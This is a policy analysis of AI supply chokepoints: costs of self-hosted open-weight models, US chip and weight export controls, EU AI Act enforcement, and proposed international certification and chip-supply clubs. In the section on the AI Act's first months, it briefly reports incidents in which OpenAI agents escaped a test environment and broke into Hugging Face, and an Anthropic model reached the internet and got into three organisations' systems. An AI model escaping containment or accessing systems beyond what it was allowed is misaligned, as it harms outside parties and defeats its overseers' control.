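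A ministry whose 10,000 employees each make 20 requests a day would use 200 million tokens a day if each answer took 1,000 tokens, including the model's hidden reasoning. If a fifth of them fell in the busiest hour, the ministry would need three servers to produce about 11,100 tokens a second, plus one in reserve. At the same answer length, a public service with a million daily users making 10 requests each would use 10 billion tokens a day. Its demand would be spread more evenly, with perhaps a tenth in the busiest hour, and it would need 56 servers plus six in reserve.

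The costs below assume that each B300 chip costs $40,000, the figure Epoch AI uses, plus $20,000 for the rest of the servers and the network, and that the hardware is replaced after four years. They also assume that each chip draws 2 kilowatts including cooling, that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that the ministry employs five engineers and the public service 20, at $100,000 each.

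| | Ministry with 10,000 staff | Service with 1 million daily users |
|---|---|---|
| B300 chips | 32 | 496 |
| Hardware per year | $0.48 million | $7.4 million |
| Electricity per year | $0.08 million | $1.3 million |
| Engineers per year | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Total per year | $1.1 million | $10.7 million |
| Cost per user per year | $106 | $11 |

These figures are rough and leave out the building and the processing of long documents. If a server ran at only 1,000 tokens a second, the government would need about five times as many chips. Still, almost any government could afford the ministry's system, and most could afford the public one. Finding people to run these systems may be harder than paying for them. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27 percent named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, and 23 percent named difficulty deploying and scaling them.

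The government would still depend on a supplier for chips, but 496 B300s are a small order. Together they are about as fast as a little over 1,000 H100s, and individual brokers have allegedly smuggled more than twice that much computing power. If the government bought Huawei's chips instead and needed twice as many, the order would be less than 0.1% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Software for running at least some models on Huawei's chips also exists. Tao reports that one free program, vLLM Ascend, supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If an embargo later stopped the government from replacing its chips, the ones it already had would take years to wear out.

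Heavier use would restore the dependence on chips. Programmers increasingly hand whole projects to AI agents, which work for hours and produce far more text than a chatbot. If each of the million users ran an agent that produced a million tokens a day, the service would need about 50,000 chips, which would cost $2 billion, excluding the rest of the hardware. No broker could discreetly supply that many, and Huawei might not want to part with 100,000 of its own. So open weights protect a country's chatbots and office software from a cut-off much better than they would protect an economy that relied on millions of agents.

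### Open models in the cut-off formula

In Clayton and colleagues' formula, open models count as supply that the coalition does not control. If the coalition can withhold every closed model and no open one, the controlled share (ω) is the closed models' share of use. The table again uses both values of the elasticity of substitution (σ), 1.78 for finance and 6 for ordinary goods, with the open shares from Vercel's gateway.

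| Open share | Controlled share (ω) | Cost after a cut-off if σ = 1.78 | Cost after a cut-off if σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of tokens, December 2025 | 0.93 | 30 times | 1.7 times |
| 56% of tokens, August 2026 | 0.44 | 2.1 times | 1.1 times |
| About 28% of spending, August 2026 | 0.72 | 5.2 times | 1.3 times |

The last row is the fairest because the formula is based on spending, not tokens, and open models are cheaper. Mozilla puts the price of a leading open model at 30 percent of Fable 5's, and at that price open models' 56 percent of tokens would be about 28 percent of spending. Even with this smaller share, a cut-off in August would have raised the cost of models by only about 30 percent if models are as easy to replace as ordinary goods (σ = 6). For office work, where switching is easy, the true σ is probably at least 6.

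The formula fails for tasks that only the newest closed models can do. The coalition controls all the models that can do them (ω = 1), and no amount of a weaker model can replace those models. The threat of exclusion is then at its strongest, but only until an open model catches up.

Vercel's figures may also overstate how much AI use a coalition would be unable to cut off. American companies host many open models, and a government could order them to drop customers in a given country. Those customers could still use the same models, but they would need either their own chips or a host outside the coalition with enough chips to serve them.

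### Whether restriction backfires

Rafal Rohozinski, a fellow at the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues in *Sovereignty by Download* that whenever Washington tightens its chip controls, it strengthens the case for DeepSeek by reminding other governments that an American president can change the terms of access. Chinese developers offer those governments models that they can adapt and run in their own jurisdiction. He sees a parallel in stablecoins, which spread where Western banks have withdrawn. If anything, open models are a better way around exclusion, since nobody can freeze a downloaded model the way an issuer can freeze a stablecoin.

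Gomes also argues, on safety grounds, that if governments restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unmonitored local copies, and regulators will see less than before. He cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but workplace behaviour is weak evidence of how countries under embargo would respond. The evidence for such workarounds is stronger for chips, which Chinese companies have both smuggled and rented abroad.

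DeepSeek's popularity in Belarus and Cuba fits the backfire argument. But the surge on Vercel's gateway happened mainly among developers who could have used any American model, and the obvious reason is price. Open models would probably have spread quickly in 2026 even without export controls, though restrictions may determine which governments are most eager to adopt them.

One argument that AI has a chokepoint is that chip controls limit the companies that make the best open models, even though the controls cannot reach the models once they are released. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had too little computing power to meet demand. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with curbs on distillation, could widen the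 performance gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, agrees that the gap "could persist for quite some time", because large training clusters cost so much.

Both sides could be right, because they mostly have different targets in mind. Scarce chips slow down Chinese developers, who want to lead, but a government in Africa or South-East Asia that only wants decent AI for its offices can use the models those developers publish. How hard it is to enforce a standard on such a government depends on how far those models lag behind the best ones. If the lag is four months, the government can refuse the standard and lose little, but it might have to reconsider if the lag is two years. So far nothing suggests that chip controls will make the lag that long.

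Gomes would rather have governments subsidise access to monitored clouds and build checks into chips. The subsidies would at least give users a reason to stay on those clouds. The checks would face the same distrust as on-chip licensing, and countries could still buy Huawei chips that lack them.

### The US control on model weights

The United States briefly had a rule that treated model weights as an export. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the BIS control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, for instance to run the model in a data centre there. The control did not cover answers sent through an API.

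BIS did not control published weights, partly because American export rules generally do not apply to information that is already public. It also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that for the time being the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open one as well, since restricting them would achieve little when a better model was freely available. As open models improved, the control would therefore have covered fewer closed models.

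The threshold was also high. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, may have fallen below it, since Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, a leading open model of early 2026, used about 5.8 × 10^24, a seventeenth of the threshold.

BIS never enforced 4E091 and deleted it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. The deletion probably changed little in practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights for commercial reasons anyway. But it left the US government without a specific licence requirement for the weights of the country's most capable models.

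### Whether developers will keep publishing

Giving away a model that was expensive to train can make sense for a developer short of chips. Krywko explains that by publishing Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot could spread the model far beyond what its own servers could support, since other companies would supply the computing power. It also gained customers' trust and attention in a market where its American rivals were better known. Nvidia has a simpler motive for supporting open models, because everyone who runs one needs chips. In September 2026 it paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, where most people download models.

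These motives may not last, because a developer that catches up with the frontier gives up more revenue by releasing its models openly. Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, was only 71 days behind the best closed model, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through an API. Alibaba still publishes many models but has kept some of its stronger ones, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, on its own servers. DeepSeek more than doubled its prices for output in August, which suggests that it also needs revenue. Amazon, however, has just published Ergo, and a company whose main business is cloud computing can afford to give away a model that brings in customers.

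Governments could also restrict open-weight models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban could have stopped American companies from publishing or hosting the models, and it could have applied to Hugging Face. Chinese developers could still have offered the same files through Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

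Beijing is better placed to cut off the supply of open-weight models. China already controls exports of some technology, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list while the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok. It could add model weights too. China would then lose much of the influence its models are gaining abroad, but officials might accept that if an open model helped someone attack Chinese power stations, or if they decided the best models were too valuable to share.

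If Chinese developers stopped publishing open models now, every existing copy would keep working, and Ergo would be the best new open model still to come from a major developer. If American developers stopped too, the existing copies would gradually fall behind the frontier. A government that had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 would be about 15 months behind a year later, and losing access to closed models would begin to hurt most of its offices only then.

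## Access to large consumer markets

A large consumer market gives its government power over sellers, unlike chips, cloud services and frontier models, which a state can withhold from buyers. A company in California or Hangzhou that wants customers in Germany has to offer a product that European law allows. If it doesn't, the European Union can fine it or order the product off the market. The EU is the best place to see what this power can achieve because it has about 450 million fairly rich inhabitants and an unusually demanding AI law, the AI Act of 2024.

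### What the AI Act asks of model developers

Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which covers the models behind all the well-known chatbots. The developer must document the model, give technical information to companies that build products on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

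These duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. The Act exempts open-weight models from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that the open model Kimi K2.5 falls below the default threshold for systemic risk, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can still put such a model in that category.

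Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Losing the market would usually cost a company far more than the fine. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion a year worldwide, a fifth of it in the EU, and keeps 30 percent of its sales as profit. The largest fine would be $300 million, while leaving the EU would cost $600 million a year in profit. By Clayton and colleagues' inequality, the developer should accept EU rules as long as they cost it less than $600 million a year.

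### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU contrasts these requests with the very cooperative approach of the previous year. The AI Office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model. These companies could act somewhat like private enforcers, although they only complain to a regulator, whereas a bank itself refuses the business.

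The Commission faced a harder case in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The AI Office then sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

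In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may lack the authority to punish either company, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. The Commission's power comes from what a company sells in Europe, so it is weaker over a model that the developer uses only internally, even though that may be the developer's most dangerous model.

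The Commission also has few people to do this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Three civil society groups pointed out in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

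The EU has postponed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. Rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, originally due in August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The omnibus did not delay the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models.

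### One version for Europe or one for everyone

Companies sometimes follow European rules worldwide, even where no government requires it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" and set out five conditions for it. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers. Finally, it must be impractical or too expensive for companies to make one version of a product for Europe and another for everyone else.

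AI meets some of these conditions easily. The EU market is large, and a developer cannot escape the rules by moving its offices, because its customers would still be in Europe. The rules are also strict by international standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it studied outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The study does not cover the United States or China. The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is less certain, since it has 36 people evaluating models.

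The most disputed condition is whether companies can sell different versions of a product in different markets, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that data protection law forced companies to rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, which left them no reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. With AI, the model is the expensive part, and it can stay the same everywhere while only European customers get the full documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so developers that sign the code will find it cheaper to follow it everywhere than to customise a model for each market.

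The developer with $10 billion in sales can illustrate the choice. Say a European safeguard costs it 1 percent of sales wherever it applies, perhaps because some customers find the model less useful. Applying the safeguard everywhere costs $100 million a year, and applying it only in Europe costs $20 million plus the cost of maintaining a second version. The developer will therefore use a single version if

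cost of a second version > cost of the safeguard outside Europe

Selling the European version outside Europe costs the developer $80 million a year. If a separate version for other markets needs only extra paperwork and a different filter, at perhaps $5 million a year, the developer will make both. If it needs a separately trained model costing $1 billion, the developer will sell the European version everywhere.

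Each argument is right about some of the duties. Documentation is easy to confine to Europe, and so are filters, which already differ between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Testing is harder to confine, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw while testing for the Commission also knows about it when serving customers elsewhere. If it retrains the model to fix the flaw, keeping the flawed version for those customers would cost extra.

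There is little evidence so far that the EU's AI Act has changed what companies do outside the EU. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the vocabulary of the EU's data protection law in their privacy policies. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are unlikely to show the effects of safety testing, and the study appeared nine months before the Commission could impose fines under the Act.

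### Products that arrived late or not at all

A company can also keep a product out of Europe. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new AI version of Siri would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no release date. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple said the law would force it to give other companies' assistants access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual introduction over 18 months. The Commission replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

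Apple had done something similar before with its first AI features, which it announced in June 2024 but did not bring to European iPhones until spring 2025. In both cases it could easily divide its product by region, and it evidently would rather lose some European business for a while than open its phones to competitors on the Commission's terms.

Such cases are fairly unusual. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that the research organisation GovAI found that 11 percent of advanced language model releases reached Europe later than the United States or not at all. GovAI attributes this to data protection rules. About nine in ten releases arrived without such a delay, which suggests that most developers consider the European market worth the trouble.

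Bans have been rarer still, and two in Italy had different effects. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. A country cannot leave the FATF's grey list nearly that quickly. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek, which had told the authority that European law did not apply to it. The order could affect DeepSeek's app and website, but Italians could still download the company's open-weight models and run them.

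These examples concern privacy and competition. No developer is known to have kept a frontier model out of Europe because of the AI Act's safety duties, though the Commission has been able to enforce those duties for only four months.

### American pressure on European rules

Most of the companies that the EU wants to regulate are American, and their government has objected. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations harmed American companies. In August he threatened such countries with tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. In December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under another digital law, the Digital Services Act. The US trade representative then named European companies that could face restrictions in America, and the State Department denied entry to Thierry Breton, a former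 European commissioner who had championed the law.

The threat over chips set one AI chokepoint, the supply of chips, against another, access to the European market. Europe makes almost none of the advanced AI chips it uses and rents most of its cloud services from American companies. A government that controls access to a market but few of the inputs its own economy needs may hesitate to use that power. Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, thinks that European enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that rules with effects abroad worked better when few people paid attention to them.

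The EU has yielded only partly to American pressure. The delays in the digital omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, may partly reflect that pressure, but European companies had also asked for delays, and the technical standards they needed were late. If Washington had been the main cause, the EU would probably have postponed the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers. The Commission also refused to exempt Apple in June 2026. It has not imposed a large fine on an American AI company or ordered one of its models off the market, either of which would be a stronger test of its willingness to resist.

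European officials now hope for less resistance. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms.

### A certificate for countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes sanctioning states by restricting their market access. This would put pressure on governments, as the FATF does, rather than on companies, as the AI Act does. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's AI laws meet a minimum standard and whether its regulators enforce them, and would certify the country as a whole. Member states would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries.

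The standard could require each country to license the training of models above a certain amount of computation (the proposed threshold is 10^24 operations), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Countries with the most advanced developers would carry out their own inspections, so that an international organisation would not learn their technical secrets. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect for them.

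Trager and colleagues borrow the method from aviation and shipping as well as from the FATF. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines but cannot ground a plane. But the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from American airports if the country does not meet ICAO standards.

A country could join such a system and leave the costly bans to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring members to impose the bans in order to be certified. A member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, so enforcing the rules would be the default. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stricter version would be harder to launch, and that other members might abandon it if a key market left. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps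 and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the regime.

### Following one car through the system

Suppose a carmaker in an uncertified country ships an electric car to a member state. The voice assistant in its dashboard runs on a model from the carmaker's country. The carmaker's engineers used the same model to find a lighter shape for the suspension arms. The brake controller comes from a supplier in a certified country, where a programmer wrote part of the code with an uncertified open-weight model.

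A customs inspector can find the voice assistant by examining the car's software, and the carmaker could replace it with a certified one for export. But no measurement of the metal suspension arm will show whether a person or a model designed it, and the brake code may look just like code a person wrote. The only evidence might be a chat log on an engineer's computer thousands of kilometres away.

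The importing country could limit the ban to AI that runs inside the product. It could enforce this rule, but the rule would barely affect the carmaker. Trager and colleagues want import standards to cover any AI involved in developing the product. That would put much more pressure on the carmaker's government, but someone would have to trace every use of AI.

Their main answer is to certify countries rather than products. If the brake supplier's government is certified, the importing country can rely on it to have kept uncertified models out. They admit that without such trust, global supply chains can make AI products "nearly inscrutable" to regulators. For mixed supply chains, they point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which tracks wood from certified forests through every company that handles it, and they note that there are technical ways to mark digital files. They concede that software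 is harder to control than physical goods and that export control systems would have to develop further to handle it.

Tracing wood is easier because a sawmill has to buy its logs from someone. An engineer can download an open-weight model for nothing and run it on a single server, far below the size at which a data centre would need a licence. Errors also add up along a supply chain. If a car has 200 suppliers and each has a 99 percent chance of correctly declaring the models it used, the chance that all the declarations are correct is

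0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent. Open-weight models are much better and more widely used than they were in 2023, so this problem has grown since Trager and colleagues wrote.

The importing country could avoid tracing by assuming that everything from an uncertified country involves uncertified AI. As more companies use AI in their work, that assumption will usually be right. But the measure would be close to a general trade embargo. It would be as disproportionate as closing a country's ordinary cloud services, and it would also hurt the importing country's consumers.

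### Whether trade law would allow it

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not normally discriminate between one another's goods, but its agreements make exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health and for essential security interests. Trager and colleagues believe bans based on an agreed international standard would probably qualify for these exceptions. A WTO panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how severely the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

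The car would be a difficult case. Its suspension arm may be identical to one designed by a person, and lawyers disagree about how far a country can ban a product because of how it was made. The carmaker's government could also propose the milder measure of testing the car. If the brakes pass, banning the car does little to protect its drivers. The importing country would have to argue that the AI model is the danger and that the ban is needed to make a foreign government regulate it.

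A club of a few states might also struggle to get its rules recognised as an international standard. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a standard-setting body counts as international only if it is open to all WTO members. The new organisation would have to let other countries join on fair terms, which the proposal already intends. Losing a WTO case might not matter much, because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 a losing government has often been able to stall a ruling by appealing.

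### Governments with nothing to sell and governments with markets of their own

An import ban does little to a government that builds AI for its own use. A security service that trains a model to watch its citizens or attack foreign networks isn't trying to export it. Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence AI out of their proposal because they expect it to need separate rules. Members could still threaten the country's other exports, but this would worry an exporter such as Vietnam more than North Korea, which already trades little with them. A ban on chip exports to the country would affect the government's own projects more directly.

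The United States and China can also use their own markets in response. An American developer that lost Europe would still have its home customers, and a Chinese one already does without most American customers. Both governments have used access to their markets for their own ends, Washington by threatening European companies and Beijing by holding up Nvidia's H200s at the border. China also requires providers of public chatbots to register them and pass a security assessment. Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that users in China, like those in Europe, must wait for the new Siri.

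## Turning national leverage into a sanction for a shared standard

The United States, China and the European Union have all used control over part of the AI economy for their own purposes. Using it to enforce a common rule is harder, because the countries under pressure need to know what the rule is and what they will gain by following it. The FATF publishes an action plan for each country on its grey list and sends a team to check once the country has carried it out. There is usually no such plan for governments that cannot buy the best American chips.

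### Denial and conditional access

Most chip controls aim to keep computing power from their targets, whatever those targets do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the agency's November rule on rented chips as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule and said the most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Neither statement mentions anything China could do to get the restrictions eased.

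Denial can make sense if the aim is to slow down a rival, but it gives the rival no reason to adopt anyone's safety rules. A little arithmetic makes the difference clear. Say that a country loses its chip supply with probability q if it refuses a standard, and keeps or regains the supply with probability r if it complies. If being without the supply costs the country L a year, it gains from complying as long as compliance costs less than

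(q + r − 1) × L

With L at $1 billion and q at 0.9, the country would accept rules costing up to $800 million a year if it were 90 percent sure of getting its chips in return, but only $400 million if it were 50 percent sure. Under pure denial, q is 1 and r is 0, so the country would accept no costly rules. A drop in the country's confidence in the promise weakens the sanction as much as an equal drop in its confidence in the threat.

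Conditional access therefore needs a standard precise enough to check, an assessor that suppliers and buyers both trust, and a believable promise to restore supply. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice could provide parts of the standard, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023 could do some of the assessing. The promise is the weakest of the three. The H200 licences gave China access although it had met no standard, and Malaysia has had the opposite experience. *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists preferential licensing among the benefits Malaysia gets under a recent trade agreement for aligning itself with US export controls and sanctions. In November 2026 BIS nevertheless added Malaysia to the countries that need a licence for AI chips. BIS cited the risk of diversion, and there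 was no independent assessor to judge whether Malaysia had met its commitments.

An AI safety standard would also have to compete with other demands on countries that buy American chips. CSIS wants Washington to license leading chips only to countries that promise to settle their exports of AI services in dollars or dollar stablecoins. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a country accepts such demands only if their combined cost is no more than it would lose by refusing. If a country would lose $1 billion a year without American chips and the dollar rule costs it $700 million, it will accept safety rules costing at most $300 million.

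### Proposals for a conditional system

Wagman (2026), a former chair of the FATF's risk group, makes the proposal closest to the FATF's methods. *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. Governments would first agree on broad norms about risks that nearly everyone accepts. They would then turn these norms into criteria about real-world outcomes, since detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Independent panels of government and industry members would assess states and companies against the criteria. Those that met them would gain trust, cooperation and access to markets, while the rest would face escalating consequences.

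Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to apply the pressure. The proposal assumes a coalition can be broad enough to make evasion difficult, but does not say which input or market its members would close off. In finance, banks supplied much of the pressure because they feared American penalties. A bad report from a G20 panel on a country's AI laws would not by itself give Nvidia or Amazon any penalty to fear.

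China's membership gives the G20 one great advantage. If the United States and China both withheld supplies, a country that lost Nvidia's chips could not turn to Huawei or count on new open-weight models from Chinese developers. Against most countries, the two together would have a much stronger chokepoint than any American coalition without China. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could block action against its friends.

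*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international body modelled on the FATF to share information and align national rules on computing power, in addition to customer checks by cloud providers. The United States and its allies could then restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that refused to oversee their data centres, much as banks limit dealings with countries that neglect the FATF's standards. To encourage countries to join, American cloud companies could report on a foreign customer to the customer's own government, if that government was an ally and shared some of the information with Washington.

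The plan depends on the United States and its partners keeping their lead in chips, which Epoch AI's forecasts support for the next few years. Heim and colleagues are less sure that other governments would want to take part. Almost every state has some interest in stopping terrorist financing, but a state that doubts the dangers of AI may use lax rules to attract investment, as Ireland used low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues also warn that the approach could seriously harm the American chip industry.

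In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) works out the conditions in more detail, using the nuclear system as a model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states without safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant. Members could reassess a state that later came into compliance.

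The agency would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. It would start with light checks, such as confirming that companies had published the safety policies they promised, and might eventually inspect the largest data centres. Members would keep a register of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. That would give distributors a reason to care where their servers end up, a reason Megaspeed's suppliers largely lacked.

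Belfield assumes that few suppliers need to agree and that buyers cannot wait them out. Each type of equipment that the nuclear supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips also make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so the agreement would leave almost all electronics trade unaffected. Each generation of chips soon becomes outdated, so a country could not stay at the frontier with a stockpile. That is right about the frontier, but a country that wants AI only for its offices could manage for years with the chips it has.

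Two other parts of Belfield's argument look weaker in December 2026. Belfield relied on assessments that smuggling was small, but Epoch AI now estimates that smuggling had provided about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging than it seems. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed not to sell reactors and fuel to most states without full inspections. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the United States lobbied for it. An AI agency could expect similar requests on behalf of the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which Belfield names as large chip importers that might resent the restrictions.

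Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries would add import bans to such export restrictions. All these schemes would also take time to build. The IAEA, for example, did not agree on its model rules for inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded.

### Who would have to agree

The United States can stop most sales of advanced chips alone, because its Foreign Direct Product Rule covers factories abroad. It needs its allies to keep a target from buying the machines and materials for a chip industry of its own. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, trace which countries hold these links, and argue that no country, including Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips without the others. The table also shows which of the holders signed the San Francisco Declaration, a November 2026 agreement on protecting AI supply chains:

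| Link in the chain | Main holders | Signed in San Francisco? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | Yes |
| Manufacturing | Taiwan | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | Yes |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands | No |
| Light sources and optics for those machines | Germany | No |
| Speciality chemicals, including light-sensitive coatings | Japan | Yes |

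One government that controls an essential link can block supply, but supply resumes only when every government that imposed a ban has lifted it. If Washington, Taipei and Seoul each had a 90 percent chance of lifting their restrictions after a country complied, and each decided independently, the chance that all three would do so would be about 73 percent. A club would therefore need to agree in advance that one finding by the assessor ends all the restrictions at once.

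The most obvious starting point for a club is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain. According to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Ten more countries joined on 25 June 2026, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU signed the same day. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by that summer.

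Critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and point out that Canada and Mexico are not members. Bean thinks it is still the best available forum but found few tangible results. One planned project would track goods in real time through ports and customs in Panama, and later in other countries, which could help catch diverted chips.

The San Francisco Declaration was meant to turn Pax Silica's principles into a working partnership. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed it on 15 November, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They promised to identify and protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and to enforce their national rules more firmly. They also proposed five working groups,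 on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security and resilience. The security and resilience group could take up a safety standard for AI models, but no group has that as its stated subject, and the declaration does not provide for an assessor or a joint sanction.

On the day of the signing, BIS released its rule on rented chips. Morrison Foerster lists Singapore, which had just signed, among the five countries that now need a licence because of diversion risks, so membership did not guarantee access. It may also be hard to build a sanctions club on Pax Silica because its organisers have presented it as a defence against sanctions. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, described signing the declaration as saying no to "weaponised dependency" in New Delhi in February (Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*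 (2026)).

Beijing sees the group as aimed at China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it an exclusive circle that is blockading the AI supply chain. China is therefore unlikely to accept an assessment by the group, however fair the criteria.

### China's rare-earth controls

A government that joins a cut-off also has to consider what the target could withhold in return. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes an even larger share of the strong magnets that contain them. Cars, wind turbines, missiles and the machines in chip factories use these magnets.

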